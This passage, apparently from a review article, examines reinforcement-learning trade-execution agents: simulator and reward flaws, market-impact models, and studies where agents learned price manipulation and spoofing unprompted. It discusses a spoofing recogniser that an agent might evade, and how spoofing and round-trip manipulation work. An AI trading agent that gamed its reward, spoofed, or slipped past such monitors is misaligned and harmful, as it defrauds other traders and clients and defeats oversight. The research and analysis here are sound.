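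The agent still had or tied for the lowest average shortfall on eight of the ten US stocks tested. On Broadcom shares its shortfall was 0.12%, against 0.65% for an even schedule. Lower market impact probably explains little of this advantage. In the Almgren–Chriss model, an even schedule normally has the lowest expected cost unless prices are trending, but here the even schedule did worse than the model's faster schedule on all ten stocks. Seven of the ten fell over the sample period, and selling faster gets better prices in a falling market.

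### The de Witt and Pakkanen agents

De Witt and Pakkanen trained their agents on one-minute data for US stocks from January to September 2022 and tested them on the following three months. Their simulator picks each order's stock, date, size and length at random, and makes it a purchase or a sale with equal probability, so an order's direction doesn't help predict the price. Prices tend to rise when real clients are buying and fall when they are selling, even apart from the impact of their orders, so these agents didn't learn what waiting usually costs.

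The reward at each minute is:

−(1 × arrival slippage + 1 × VWAP slippage + 1 × schedule deviation + 0.1 × unfinished shares)

- Both slippage terms use the average price so far.
- Schedule deviation is the gap between the actual and target participation rates, as a fraction of the target, times the stock's volatility per minute.
- The last term is the fraction of the order still to trade, times the same volatility.

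A stock with a daily volatility of 2% has a volatility of about 10 bp per minute. If all four terms are in basis points, trading at twice the target rate lowers the agent's reward by 10 bp in that minute, and leaving the whole order untraded lowers it by 1 bp.

Because the slippage terms are running averages, an early purchase counts again in every later reward. Suppose an agent makes three equal purchases at 4, 6 and 7 bp above the arrival price. Its average after each purchase is 4, 5 and 5.7 bp, and the penalties add up to 14.7. In reverse order, the averages are 7, 6.5 and 5.7 bp, and the penalties add up to 19.2, although the slippage on the order is still 5.7 bp. As printed, the formula penalises an agent less if it leaves its most expensive purchases until last.

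The agent chooses among nine trading speeds, from zero to twice the target rate. The target rate spreads the remaining shares over the volume still expected. The agent can only trade in the order's direction, so a buying agent can't push the price up and then sell.

The simulator starts from the historical VWAP for each minute and makes it worse by the agent's accumulated impact:

I_t = Σ G_0 × e^(−ℓ/τ) × γ × √(q/V)

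The sum runs over the agent's earlier trades. For a trade ℓ minutes ago, q is its size and V is the market's volume in that minute. G_0 and γ set the strength of the impact, and τ sets how quickly it fades. De Witt and Pakkanen estimated these parameters separately for each stock by regressing one-minute returns on earlier trades in the market. They kept only stocks for which the model explained more than 2% of the out-of-sample variation in returns (an R² above 0.02), which excluded about a third of the stocks. The R² for the remaining stocks ranged up to about 0.10.

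Such a low figure is normal for one-minute returns, which are mostly noise, and it doesn't show that the average impact is wrong. But it leaves the speed of decay poorly determined. Some unrestricted estimates of τ were negative, which would mean that impact grows with time, so De Witt and Pakkanen restricted τ to between 30 seconds and 180 minutes. Even with τ at 180 minutes, only 11% of an impact remains after a full trading day. In their data, Bucci and colleagues found that about half of the peak impact remained at the next day's close.

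The formula also makes buying in bursts cheaper than buying steadily, which is probably not true in real markets. It takes the square root of each minute's trading separately and adds up the results. An agent that buys a double quantity every other minute therefore causes √2 units of impact in two minutes, while one that buys steadily causes 2. With τ at ten minutes, the first agent's impact cost over a long order would be about a third lower. Under the square-root law for whole parent orders, impact depends on the order's total size, so buying in bursts saves nothing. The schedule penalty in this study discourages bursts, but an agent trained on slippage alone could easily learn to use them.

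On the 4,900 test orders, the results were:

| Strategy | Arrival slippage (bp) | Standard error (bp) | Total cost (bp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with a convolutional network | 2.13 | 0.92 | 178.7 |
| Random choice among the nine speeds | 3.77 | 0.96 | 217.6 |
| Agent with a simpler network | 3.78 | 0.93 | 178.3 |
| Constant share of volume | 4.07 | 0.97 | 211.7 |
| VWAP schedule | 5.23 | 1.01 | 476.1 |
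| Even schedule (TWAP) | 7.01 | 0.90 | 302.9 |

The best agent beat the VWAP schedule by 3.10 bp, but a policy that chose speeds at random also beat the schedule by 1.46 bp, nearly half as much. De Witt and Pakkanen report a statistically significant advantage over the three conventional schedules but report no such test against the random policy. The simpler agent matched the best one on total cost, a broader measure that includes a charge for holding unfinished shares. Training improved that measure but left the simpler agent's slippage against the benchmark no better than random.

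In a further experiment, De Witt and Pakkanen evaluated 128,000 variants of the better agent and kept the cheapest for each of nine combinations of volatility and liquidity. On new orders, these specialists did better than the original agent in four combinations and worse in five. The worst cost 30% more than the original, which De Witt and Pakkanen attributed to overfitting in illiquid stocks.

### Replayed, calculated and reacting markets

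An agent can only learn to avoid market impact that its simulator models. The simplest simulators replay historical prices and model almost none. *A Modular Framework for Reinforcement Learning Optimal Execution* (De Meer Pardo, Auth and Dascalu, 2022) trained an agent on snapshots of the Bitcoin futures order book, taken every tenth of a second. The agent's reward was the money it saved compared with an even schedule on the same data.

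They list "No market impact" among the differences between their simulator and a real market, and warn that it may fill orders from the same standing offer more than once. If 500 shares are on offer at $166.00 and the agent buys them, the next snapshot still shows 500 shares at $166.00. An agent in such a market could buy 2,250 shares in half a second without raising the price. Hafsi and Vittori point out that even in replay simulators where the agent gets worse prices as it uses up the order book, the price has to return to the historical record afterwards, so the agent pays only for temporary impact.

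An agent in a replayed market has little impact to avoid, so it mostly learns to time its trades, and it may learn patterns that were accidents of the data. *Intern Spotlight* (2026), from the trading firm Hudson River Trading, describes a research project with this problem, in which an agent used forecasts of short-term returns to trade towards a target position. One learning algorithm produced policies in which a tiny change in market conditions could cause a large change in trading, most likely because it had fitted noise. Starting the training episodes from random positions didn't fix this. A different algorithm was more stable and more profitable, but tended to leave its positions slightly unfilled.

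De Witt and Pakkanen's simulator and the one in *TT-DAC-PS* use a formula to add the impact of the agent's trades to historical prices. This gives the agent a reason to limit its impact, but other traders' orders stay as recorded. The agent's first purchase can't make a seller withdraw or prompt someone to buy ahead of its next purchase, except to the extent that the formula accounts for such reactions.

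Cheridito and Weiss show how much other traders' reactions can matter. Their agent has 150 seconds to sell 60 lots (units of the asset) in a market where about 100 lots normally trade in that time. In the first version of the market, all other traders place and cancel orders at random. In the second, some of them respond to an imbalance between buy and sell orders in the book. The results below are average prices, in ticks relative to the best bid at the start.

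| Selling method | Random traders only | With reacting traders |
|---|---|---|
| One limit order for all 60 lots | −1.09 | −3.36 |
| Ten smaller limit orders at equal intervals | −1.40 | −0.96 |
| Trained agent | −0.72 | −0.25 |

A single large limit order beats the evenly spaced ones when the market has only random traders, but does far worse when other traders can react, because they see the order and start selling too. The trained agents placed large orders close to the best price in the random market and held more of the order back in the reactive one. Cheridito and Weiss didn't move an agent from one market to the other, but the results for the single limit order suggest that an agent trained on historical data could do much worse when real traders can see its orders.

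In a third version, another trader steadily buys or sells a large position. The trained agent sold 60 lots at an average of 0.23 ticks above the initial bid, while evenly spaced orders got 1.45 ticks below it. The agent sold quickly when the other trader was selling and waited when the other trader was buying. Some of its advantage came from anticipating the other trader's order, and the reward doesn't count that trader's loss.

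Simulated traders react only as their designers specify. Hafsi and Vittori trained an agent to buy 20,000 shares in 30 minutes in ABIDES, a simulator with about 1,100 software traders. Of these traders, 102 estimate the stock's fundamental value and trade towards it. The agent's purchases can't change that value, so these traders tend to pull the price back after a purchase. If price impact lasts longer in real markets, the simulator understates the agent's trading costs. The trained agent bought at almost exactly the arrival price and clearly beat a schedule that spread purchases evenly over time. But a random policy also beat that schedule, with about half its shortfall, so the schedule was an easy benchmark.

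Espana and colleagues use a model in which the rate of new orders depends on how many shares are already waiting at each price, using data from France Télécom shares in 2010–2012. When an agent buys all the shares offered at the best ask, the midpoint rises by 0.8 ticks on average and then partly falls back. When it buys only half of them, the price doesn't move at first but then tends to drift upwards. A formula that charges a fixed amount per share would not capture this difference.

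In the study by Espana and colleagues, an agent that saw only the time, its remaining order and the ask price did slightly worse than an even schedule. When the agent could also see the quantities on offer and buy half of the shares available at the best ask, its average shortfall fell to about 1.0 tick per share, against 1.5 for the even schedule. Much of that gain probably came from buying when many shares were on offer, which is a real saving for the investor. The study doesn't compare prices after each strategy's trades, so it can't show whether the investor's next order would have cost more.

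### The gap at the end of an episode

Even if a simulator models impact correctly, a reward that ends with the order can't account for all of it. In the Almgren–Chriss equations, the permanent impact of a purchase raises the price of later purchases but not the price of that purchase itself. The reward therefore leaves out the permanent impact of the last purchase, because no purchases follow it.

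Take the earlier example in which buying 100,000 shares permanently raises the price by 5 cents. If the agent buys in two halves, the second half costs 2.5 cents a share more because of the first, so the reward includes $1,250 of permanent impact. The second half raises the price by another 2.5 cents, for which the agent pays nothing. In general, the reward includes:

½γ(X² − Σn_k²)

This is zero for a single purchase of all X shares and approaches $2,500 for many tiny purchases. *TT-DAC-PS* calculates prices in the same order and makes the agent sell everything it has left in the final step. That sale can be large, and its permanent impact isn't charged to any trade. In this model, the omission makes the reward understate the cost of large trades, but it can't make the next order more expensive because the final price is the same for every schedule.

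When price impact fades over time, the agent's schedule does affect the next order. Hafsi and Vittori cite a model by Anna Obizhaeva and Jiang Wang in which the cheapest schedule trades most heavily at the start and at the end. Trading heavily at the end costs little because the order has no later purchases whose prices it would raise.

Suppose impact is proportional to size and half of it disappears in about a third of the trading day. The schedule with the lowest shortfall then buys a quarter of the order at the open, half at a steady rate and a quarter at the close. An alternative is to buy a third at the open and the rest steadily, with no large purchase at the close. If the fund buys on Monday by one of these schedules, and on Tuesday buys the same amount again by the first schedule, the costs are as follows. (The order is large enough for the first schedule to cost 20 bp, and impact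 doesn't fade overnight.)

| | Monday with a large final purchase | Monday without one |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's slippage from the arrival price | 20.0 bp | 22.2 bp |
| Impact left in the price on Monday evening | 40.0 bp | 26.7 bp |
| Tuesday's slippage from the arrival price | 0.0 bp | 6.7 bp |
| Tuesday's cost from the price without Monday's order | 40.0 bp | 33.3 bp |

The large final purchase saves 2.2 bp on Monday but costs the fund 6.7 bp on Tuesday. Tuesday's score still improves, because the arrival price is high and the market price falls back during the day as Monday's impact fades. Averaged over the two days, measured slippage is 10.0 bp with the final purchase and 14.4 bp without it, while the fund's real cost is 30.0 bp with it and 27.8 bp without it. An agent trained on either day's slippage, or on both, would choose the more expensive schedule.

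De Witt and Pakkanen's simulator has this gap because each new order starts from historical prices, with no impact from earlier orders. Espana and colleagues end the episode as soon as the agent has bought its last share. Hafsi and Vittori's depth penalty partly closes the gap because it also applies to the last purchase.

The published agents don't seem to have exploited this by trading heavily at the end of the order. De Witt and Pakkanen's agents traded faster early on, as did Hafsi and Vittori's, and the agent of Espana and colleagues slowed down slightly towards the end. Penalties for unfinished shares encourage early trading, which leaves more time for impact to fade, and speed limits make a large final purchase difficult. These features may have protected the investor's later orders by accident. If so, removing them to get a purer measure of slippage would also remove that protection.

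### Agents in use

Banks have published much less about the agents that trade for clients. RBC names the benchmarks of its two Aiden agents, VWAP and the arrival price. A 2017 Financial Times report made JPMorgan's agent, LOXM, public and described its aim as trading client orders as fast as possible at the best price. That description doesn't identify a benchmark, and the two goals conflict for any order large enough to move the market. The broker Quantitative Brokers has also explored agents for the arrival price and VWAP, but the evidence in Huang's *Reinforcement Learning For Trade Execution* comes from simulations.

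In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reviewed research up to August 2026 and found few audited records of AI systems trading real money. They focus mainly on investment profit, but their point that a simulation subtracts only the trading costs included in its model applies equally to execution.

None of the execution studies described here documents a deployed agent exploiting its benchmark. They tested agents in simulators, so the lack of such a case is weak evidence about Aiden or LOXM. A bank could also miss this exploitation in its own records. Suppose one agent's orders leave 2 bp more impact in the next day's price than another's. If daily volatility is 2%, the bank would need about 80,000 independent orders from each agent to measure that difference with a standard error of 1 bp. It would also have to record prices after each order ended, which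 neither benchmark requires.

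## Agents that learn to manipulate prices

An agent that may both buy and sell can push the price in one direction and then trade in the other. A round trip is a sequence of purchases and sales that ends with no position. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. The trader has no view on where the price is heading and profits only from how the price responds to trades. The definition doesn't require deception or intent, so it differs from the legal meaning of the term.

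### A round trip that pays

Suppose each trade permanently moves the price by the square root of its size, so that one unit moves it by $1 and four units move it by $2. The price starts at $100, and each trade fills halfway between the price before it and the price after it. A trader buys four units one at a time, paying $100.50, $101.50, $102.50 and $103.50, or $408 in total, which raises the price to $104. Selling all four in one trade lowers the price to $102 and brings in $103 a unit, or $412 in total. The round trip makes $4 before other costs and leaves the price $2 higher than it started.

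If impact were proportional to size, the sale would lower the price by $4, back to $100. The trader would receive an average of $102 a unit, or $408 in total, the same amount they paid. The profit therefore comes from the shape of the impact curve, which makes four small trades move the price more than one large trade of the same total size.

The profit also depends on the prices at which trades fill. In Huberman and Stanzl's simplest model, each trade fills at a price that includes its full impact. The four-unit round trip then loses $2, but a six-unit one makes about 30 cents and a hundred-unit one makes $3,950. Huberman and Stanzl prove that if permanent impact stays the same over time, it must be proportional to trade size. Otherwise a trader could make unlimited expected profits, which would grow faster than the risk. Temporary impact can have a more general form. *Permanent market impact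 can be nonlinear* (2013) points out that the proportionality requirement conflicts with the roughly square-root impact that researchers usually measure.

### Buying on the way to selling

An execution agent has an order to complete, so its buys and sells don't cancel out. It could still use a weaker kind of manipulation, called transaction-triggered price manipulation, in which a seller also buys along the way and so has a lower expected cost than under any sell-only schedule. Palmari, Lillo and Eisler (2024) define it in *Optimal execution in a time-varying environment*, using implementation shortfall to measure cost.

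This can happen when it is easier to move the price at one time of day than at another. Suppose an agent has to sell 10,000 shares and the price is $50.00. In the morning, a trade of 10,000 shares moves the price permanently by 3 cents and fills 3 cents away from the price before the trade. In the afternoon the market is deeper, and a trade of the same size fills only 1 cent away. These effects are proportional to the size of the trade.

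| Schedule | Morning | Afternoon | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell half in each period | Sells 5,000 at $49.985 | Sells 5,000 at $49.980 | $175 |
| Sell everything in the afternoon | No trade | Sells 10,000 at $49.990 | $100 |
| Buy first | Buys 5,000 at $50.015 | Sells 15,000 at $50.000 | $75 |

No round trip makes money in this market. A trader who buys 10,000 shares in the morning and sells them in the afternoon loses $100. But the agent saves $25 by buying first, because its purchase raises the price of the 10,000 shares the agent already had to sell. Palmari and colleagues find that the risk of such manipulation arises when permanent impact falls too quickly during the day relative to temporary impact. They estimate that both kinds of impact varied considerably within the day for Microsoft shares in June 2021.

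### Which combinations of impact and decay allow it

Impact that fades can remove these profits, depending on how it fades. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, derived limits on how impact can decay, given how it varies with trade size, if round trips are to be unprofitable on average. Exponential decay, in which impact shrinks by a fixed fraction in each unit of time, meets this condition only if impact is proportional to trade size. Exponential decay removes almost nothing over a short enough time, so a fast trader faces nearly permanent impact and can carry out the round trip described above. Power-law decay avoids this problem because it is extremely fast at first.

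Even a power law must meet two conditions to rule out profitable round trips. If impact grows with trading speed to the power δ and decays with time to the power −β, then δ + β must be at least 1, and β must be at least about 0.415. Square-root impact therefore needs a β of at least 0.5. The value of 0.22 that Bucci and colleagues fitted to the decline after real orders meets neither condition. This is weak evidence that such round trips are profitable in stocks. More likely, the formula is wrong about round trips because it describes the average impact of ordinary orders, few of which resembled round trips.

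De Witt and Pakkanen's simulator combines square-root impact with exponential decay, which Gatheral found incompatible, but its agents may trade only in the direction of their order. This restriction prevents both round trips and transaction-triggered manipulation under any impact formula, because a round trip needs both purchases and sales, and transaction-triggered manipulation needs at least one trade in the opposite direction.

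A model can meet Gatheral's conditions and still allow price manipulation. In *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact*, Curato, Gatheral and Lillo (2014) searched numerically for the way to buy 10% of the market's volume in 100 intervals with the lowest expected implementation shortfall. The results below are for a β of 0.45 and are in the model's own units.

| Impact exponent δ | Smooth buying schedule | Best schedule found, purchases only | Best schedule found, sales allowed |
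|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.0116 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 0.80 | 0.0179 | 0.0162 | 0.0138 |
| 0.60 | 0.0251 | 0.0201 | 0.0047 |
| 0.55 | 0.0275 | 0.0212 | −0.0029 |

In the last row the cost of buying is negative. The cheapest schedule has a few short bursts of buying separated by long periods of slow selling. It works because slow selling lowers the price much more per share than a burst of buying raises it. Curato and colleagues conclude that the model is mis-specified. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) notes that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that it was still an open problem whether any sufficient conditions exist.

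A bid–ask spread makes the extra trading more expensive. When Curato and colleagues added a spread that cost a tenth as much as the impact of an even schedule, the lowest cost rose from −0.0029 to 0.0059. A spread that cost half as much as the impact raised it to 0.026. The best schedule still included some selling in both cases.

If an agent can only buy, its cost is always positive, but the best schedule then buys in a few bursts with long gaps between them. This schedule costs 23% less than the smooth schedule in the last row of the table. The agent can still exploit the formula by trading in bursts, as it could in De Witt and Pakkanen's simulator.

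### Learning to push the price up

In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent in a market where round trips can be profitable. The agent starts with no shares and must end with none after 21 steps. It can buy or sell up to 15 units per step and observes only the time, its holdings and the price. Permanent impact is proportional to trade size to the power 0.1, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26% further. Temporary impact is proportional to trade size.

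After 500 training episodes, the agent bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last step. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional optimiser that used the correct impact formula but estimated its parameters from either 500 or 5,000 simulated orders. They tested each method on 1,000 simulated price paths and repeated the estimation 100 times.

| Volatility per step | Agent's average profit | Optimiser, 500 orders | Optimiser, 5,000 orders |
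|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0168 | 0.0011 | −0.5942 | −0.4082 |

The agent's profit was statistically significant at the two lower levels of volatility but not at the highest. In this model, volatility does not change a strategy's expected profit, but it adds noise that makes the profit harder to learn from and harder to detect. At the highest level, the profit on a single round trip had a standard deviation of 0.0434. If the agent's true average profit is still 0.0005, a test would need about 30,000 round trips to distinguish it from zero.

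It is unclear which row comes closest to a real stock. Tsaknaki and colleagues based the highest level on Microsoft's volatility, which would suggest that the agent couldn't profit reliably in a realistic market, but they appear to have used the volatility over a whole order for each of the 21 steps. Spread over the steps, it would be about 0.0037 per step, close to the middle row.

The agent also had less to discover than the title suggests. Its reward for each step, as printed, is the price times the quantity bought, minus the temporary cost, so buying earns a reward in itself. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed the sign of the first term, which makes the reward match the cash the agent receives, the agent learned to sell first. The model is symmetrical, so selling first and buying back at the end is just as profitable as buying first and selling at the end. The immediate reward therefore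 determined whether the agent bought or sold first, and the agent mainly had to learn how much to trade.

The agent still had to learn to keep its purchases small. According to the model's profit formula, twenty equal purchases followed by one sale lose money if each purchase is larger than about 0.14 units, less than a hundredth of what the agent was allowed to buy. The most this pattern can earn is about 0.0005, roughly what the agent made. A strategy computed with the true parameters averaged 0.0023 to 0.0025 at the two lower volatilities, so the agent found a profitable manipulation but not the best one.

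### Learning to spoof

Spoofing means moving the price with orders the trader intends to cancel. A trader who wants to sell might place large buy orders just below the market price, wait for others to react to the apparent demand, sell at the higher price and cancel the buy orders. In *Learning Unfair Trading*, an early study, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave a learning agent spoofing as a ready-made action, so it only had to learn when to use it.

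Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave his agent only ordinary actions. It could buy at the market price, place a buy order slightly below it, sell its holdings, cancel or refresh its orders, or do nothing. Its reward was the profit or loss on each completed trade, minus a small charge for every message to the exchange. The simulated market contained 1,000 traders with their own estimates of the stock's value and ten fast traders who predicted prices from imbalances in the order book. In each of ten runs, Byrd trained the agent for ten market days and tested it on ten more.

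Byrd measured spoofing by writing a program that spoofed deliberately and training a neural network to recognise its behaviour. The recogniser scores a trader's last 20 actions between zero and one. The table gives average daily results. The order size is 2,500 shares in the cases where the agent could place buy orders below the market, but the recogniser's score for the unrestricted agent is an average over several order sizes.

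| Agent | Agent's profit | Result for a typical order-book trader | Recogniser's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can only buy at the market price, sell or wait | $405 | −$1,776 | 0.000 |
| All actions | $61,764 | −$756,587 | 0.755 |
| All actions, reward reduced for spoofing | $19,987 | −$86,130 | 0.072 |
| All actions, choices adjusted for spoofing | $21,871 | −$83,964 | 0.043 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof although nothing in its reward referred to spoofing. With orders of 1,500 shares, it made even more, $120,997 a day. In the second row of the table, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day. Less than 1% of that went to the agent, and almost all the rest went to the 1,000 other traders, whom the order-book traders had presumably been exploiting.

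Byrd then used the recogniser in two ways to discourage spoofing. The first method multiplies the profit on each trade by one minus the recogniser's score, so a profitable trade that looks like spoofing earns almost nothing. The second adds each possible action to the agent's recent history before the agent chooses, scores the result with the recogniser, and makes high-scoring actions less likely. Each method cut the recogniser's average score by at least nine tenths and left the agent with about a third of its profit.

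Byrd concludes that these agents make a good profit without spoofing. He tested this with the same recogniser that shaped their training, so a low score could also mean that they had found a kind of manipulation it misses. The profits give some reason to suspect this, since the ten order-book traders still lost about $770,000 a day in total, compared with $14,000 when the agent couldn't place or cancel waiting orders. Some of the difference may come from honest use of limit orders. A second recogniser, kept out of training, would have helped to settle the question. Byrd warns that the method can only prevent behaviour that the recogniser detects.

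In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas study the market conditions under which spoofing is the best strategy, regardless of the learning algorithm used. Their agent is a market maker that maximizes its wealth minus a penalty for holding a large position. It can place small or large limit orders, trade at the market price or do nothing. Spoofing takes a sequence of these actions, such as placing a large sell order and then a small buy order.

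The sequence works because other traders respond to imbalances in the order book. In Nasdaq data for April 2023, a buy order for Apple shares at the best bid had a 15.0% chance of filling within a second when the book was balanced, 22.0% when sell orders dominated and 11.8% when buy orders did. A large sell order can therefore help a trader who wants to buy. But somebody may fill the sell order and leave the trader with an unwanted position, so an agent with a smaller penalty for holding positions spoofs more often. A narrower bid–ask spread makes spoofing less attractive.

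In every stock they examined, Cartea and colleagues found a range of penalties for which the best strategy includes spoofing. They calculated this from market data rather than by having an agent trade on Nasdaq. Their basic model assumes that a large order always tilts the book and that the tilt lasts into the next period, but they found that the result also holds if the order only sometimes tilts the book. The model does not account for other traders learning to ignore such orders.

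### Moving a benchmark

A trader can also accept losses in the market to gain on something linked to the market price. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) uses the VWAP of a simulated security as the benchmark. One manipulator trades with ten other traders and holds a contract whose value moves by 40 times any change in the VWAP, either in the same direction or in the opposite one. The manipulator can hold at most ten units of the security itself, so the benchmark matters far more to it than its position in the security.

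Shearer and colleagues had the manipulator draw a price at random around its own valuation, as the other traders did, and then shift it in the direction that helped its contract. They simulated five sizes of shift, including zero, and looked for combinations of strategies in which no trader would gain by changing its own strategy. The manipulator always chose a shift of 2,500, on a security worth about 100,000. It lost money on its trades but gained more on the contract. The other traders benefited because the manipulator offered them better prices. People outside the market who held contracts on the other side of the benchmark lost.

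This manipulator didn't learn its strategy. A later study, *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022), also used deep reinforcement learning to produce strategies. Manipulation again reduced the manipulator's trading profit and significantly increased its gain from the benchmark.

### What carries over to a shortfall reward

None of these learning agents had implementation shortfall as its reward. Tsaknaki and colleagues, Byrd, and Cartea and colleagues used versions of trading profit, and the benchmark manipulators had outside holdings. The difference between profit and shortfall is smaller than it seems. For a buy order of X shares that the agent must finish:

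shortfall = Σ x_j·p_j − X·P_0

The sum is the cash the agent spends, with sales counted as negative purchases, and P_0 is the arrival price. The agent can't change the second term, so minimising shortfall means spending as little cash as possible. If X is zero, the shortfall is the negative of trading profit. A shortfall agent that may both buy and sell therefore has the same incentive as the agent Tsaknaki and colleagues trained, but it must also complete an order.

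The spoofing results also apply here, since a buyer whose bids fill more often pays the spread less often. The benchmark manipulation results apply to VWAP rewards but not to arrival-price rewards. An agent that buys 100,000 shares and is graded against VWAP gains $1,000 on its score for every cent it adds to the VWAP, as if it held a contract on 100,000 shares that settles at the benchmark price. An agent graded against the arrival price has no such exposure, because that price is fixed.

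Restricting the agent to its order's direction therefore matters more than choosing shortfall over profit as the reward. The restriction must cover waiting orders as well as trades, because a buyer spoofs by placing sell orders meant to go unfilled.

A restriction on each order separately might also be too weak if a broker trains its agents on the combined cost of all its clients' orders, which would normally discourage them from shifting costs between clients. In the square-root example, suppose one client wants to buy four units and another wants to sell four, and both orders arrive when the price is $100. An agent that buys in single units and then sells all four in one trade gives the buyer a shortfall of $8 and the seller a gain of $12. The combined score is $4 better than if both orders traded at the arrival price, although each client's order goes only one way. The broker could have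 matched the two clients at $100 with no market impact.

### Weak markets and faulty simulators

An agent that profits from manipulation in a simulator may have found a weakness of real markets or an error in the simulator's impact formula. If the weakness is real, other traders or holders of linked contracts lose money. If it exists only in the simulator, the agent's client loses money in live trading, because the agent makes unnecessary trades that don't have the expected effect.

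Those losses can be much larger than the gains. At the lowest volatility in the experiment by Tsaknaki and colleagues, the optimiser that estimated its parameters from 500 orders lost 0.107 on average, more than 40 times what a strategy with the true parameters earned. It lost this much even though its formula was correct, which a designer working with real data can't count on.

Round trips that profit from a fixed impact formula are probably simulator errors in most cases. Donier, Bonart and colleagues (2014), in *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact*, describe a model that reproduces the square-root law and rules out price manipulation. Itkin's model has similar properties, provided the number of shares on display stays constant. In that model, pushing the price up attracts other sellers. They are still selling when the manipulator starts to sell, so the price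 falls further than the manipulator's sale alone would push it. Round trips can therefore lose money in a market with roughly square-root impact. The simulator error is to give each trade an impact that doesn't depend on what the same trader has just done.

Spoofing is better documented outside simulators. Byrd cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange, and the CFTC filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one settlement of $920 million. The response to order-book imbalance that makes spoofing profitable also appears in the Nasdaq data. The dollar amounts in Byrd's experiment are less realistic, because his order-book traders kept losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day without changing their strategy. Real firms would probably adapt or withdraw, which would reduce the spoofer's profit and might leave fewer shares on offer for everyone.

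### Intent

US law defines spoofing as placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. Byrd notes that the CFTC's guidance excludes reckless trading, and concludes that an agent that spoofs without anyone having planned it may not currently break the rule. Tsaknaki and colleagues observe that trading agents challenge rules designed around human intent and accountability.

The client only wanted a low trading cost, and the designer wrote a reward based on prices and quantities. The agent places large orders and later cancels them because that sequence earned higher rewards in training. A court could examine the network and the training records and find no point at which a person decided to deceive anyone. If the broker notices the pattern and keeps the agent running, the result would be hard to call an accident. But a rule that depends on what the broker knew gives the broker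 a reason not to check how the agent trades.

Cartea and colleagues found that their market maker sometimes does better if its large order fills, because it can then quickly close the position at a profit with an order on the other side. The large order still misleads other traders about supply and demand, but even a human who followed this strategy could truthfully deny intending to cancel the order before execution.

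Some existing rules avoid the need to prove intent by regulating the firm's precautions. Cartea and colleagues point to EU standards that require firms to test their algorithms for unintended behaviour and for contributions to disorderly trading. Byrd suggests that regulators could recommend or require several recognisers for different kinds of manipulation. Under such rules, a regulator would have to show only that the firm failed to test or monitor its agent.

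## Several shortfall-minimising agents in one market

The agents described so far learned alone, among traders who followed fixed rules or reacted in simple ways. If several brokers use agents with the same reward, some of them will trade the same stock at the same time, and each agent's sales will lower the price the others get.

### The race to sell first

Suppose two funds each want to sell 30,000 shares today, and each uses an agent rewarded with the negative of its own shortfall. Each agent decides how many shares to sell in the morning and sells the rest in the afternoon. The price starts at $50.00. For every 10,000 shares the two agents sell in total, the price falls by 1 cent for all sales in that half of the day, and it doesn't recover afterwards.

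| Morning sales (A / B) | Morning price | Afternoon price | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 / 15,000 | $49.970 | $49.940 | $1,350 | $1,350 |
| 20,000 / 15,000 | $49.965 | $49.940 | $1,300 | $1,425 |
| 20,000 / 20,000 | $49.960 | $49.940 | $1,400 | $1,400 |

Selling evenly minimises the two funds' combined cost. But if B sells evenly, A can save $50 by moving 5,000 shares to the morning, which costs B an extra $75. B can then cut its own cost from $1,425 to $1,400 by doing the same. When each fund sells 20,000 shares in the morning, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because neither can lower its cost by changing only its own schedule. Each pays $50 more than if both had sold evenly.

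Kearns and Shi (2025), in *Algorithmic Aspects of Strategic Trading*, explain such races by two opposing effects. Permanent impact makes each trader want to go first, and one trader's gain from doing so is essentially the other's loss. Temporary impact, which in their model depends on everyone's trades in the same period, makes traders want to avoid each other. Racing is wasteful because it crowds both traders into the same early periods. In one of their examples, two traders each have five days to buy ten shares. When permanent impact is twice as strong as temporary impact, both buy all ten on the first day.

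Schied and Zhang (2013), in *A state-constrained differential game arising in optimal portfolio liquidation*, proved that a game of this kind with Almgren–Chriss impact and any number of traders has exactly one equilibrium in which every trader fixes its schedule in advance. They explain that each agent sees a rival's permanent impact as a price trend. Here the trend is downwards, which is a reason to sell sooner.

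The waste is modest in models where impact fades. Campbell and Nutz (2025), in *Optimal Execution among N Traders with Transient Price Impact*, compare the equilibrium with the schedule that a central planner would choose for everyone. If half of the impact disappears in about a third of the trading period, their formulas put the extra impact cost at about 4% for two traders and 11% for very many. (These figures leave out a charge on large single trades, without which their game has no equilibrium.)

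Traders with no order of their own do more damage, because they can sell ahead of a large seller and buy back later. With the same decay, one such trader raises the seller's impact cost by about 18%, and very many raise it by about a third. *High-frequency limit of Nash equilibria in a market impact game* (2015) finds that higher transaction costs discourage this predatory trading, which lets both traders use cheaper schedules.

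### Two agents learn together

*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2026; first released in 2024) tested whether trained agents reach the equilibrium. Each of the two agents had to sell 100 shares, initially priced at $10, in ten steps. An agent saw the time, its own remaining shares and the latest midpoint, but nothing about its rival. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total future reward of each possible sale. Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs at each of three levels of volatility, with 5,000 practice orders per pair, and tested each pair on 2,500 more.

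When prices had almost no random movement, both agents in most pairs paid less than in equilibrium, and their average schedule was close to even. At the two higher levels of volatility, both agents paid less than in equilibrium in roughly half of the pairs. In most of the others, one agent sold quickly at a low cost while the other sold slowly at a high cost. Agents trained at one level of volatility behaved much the same when tested at another.

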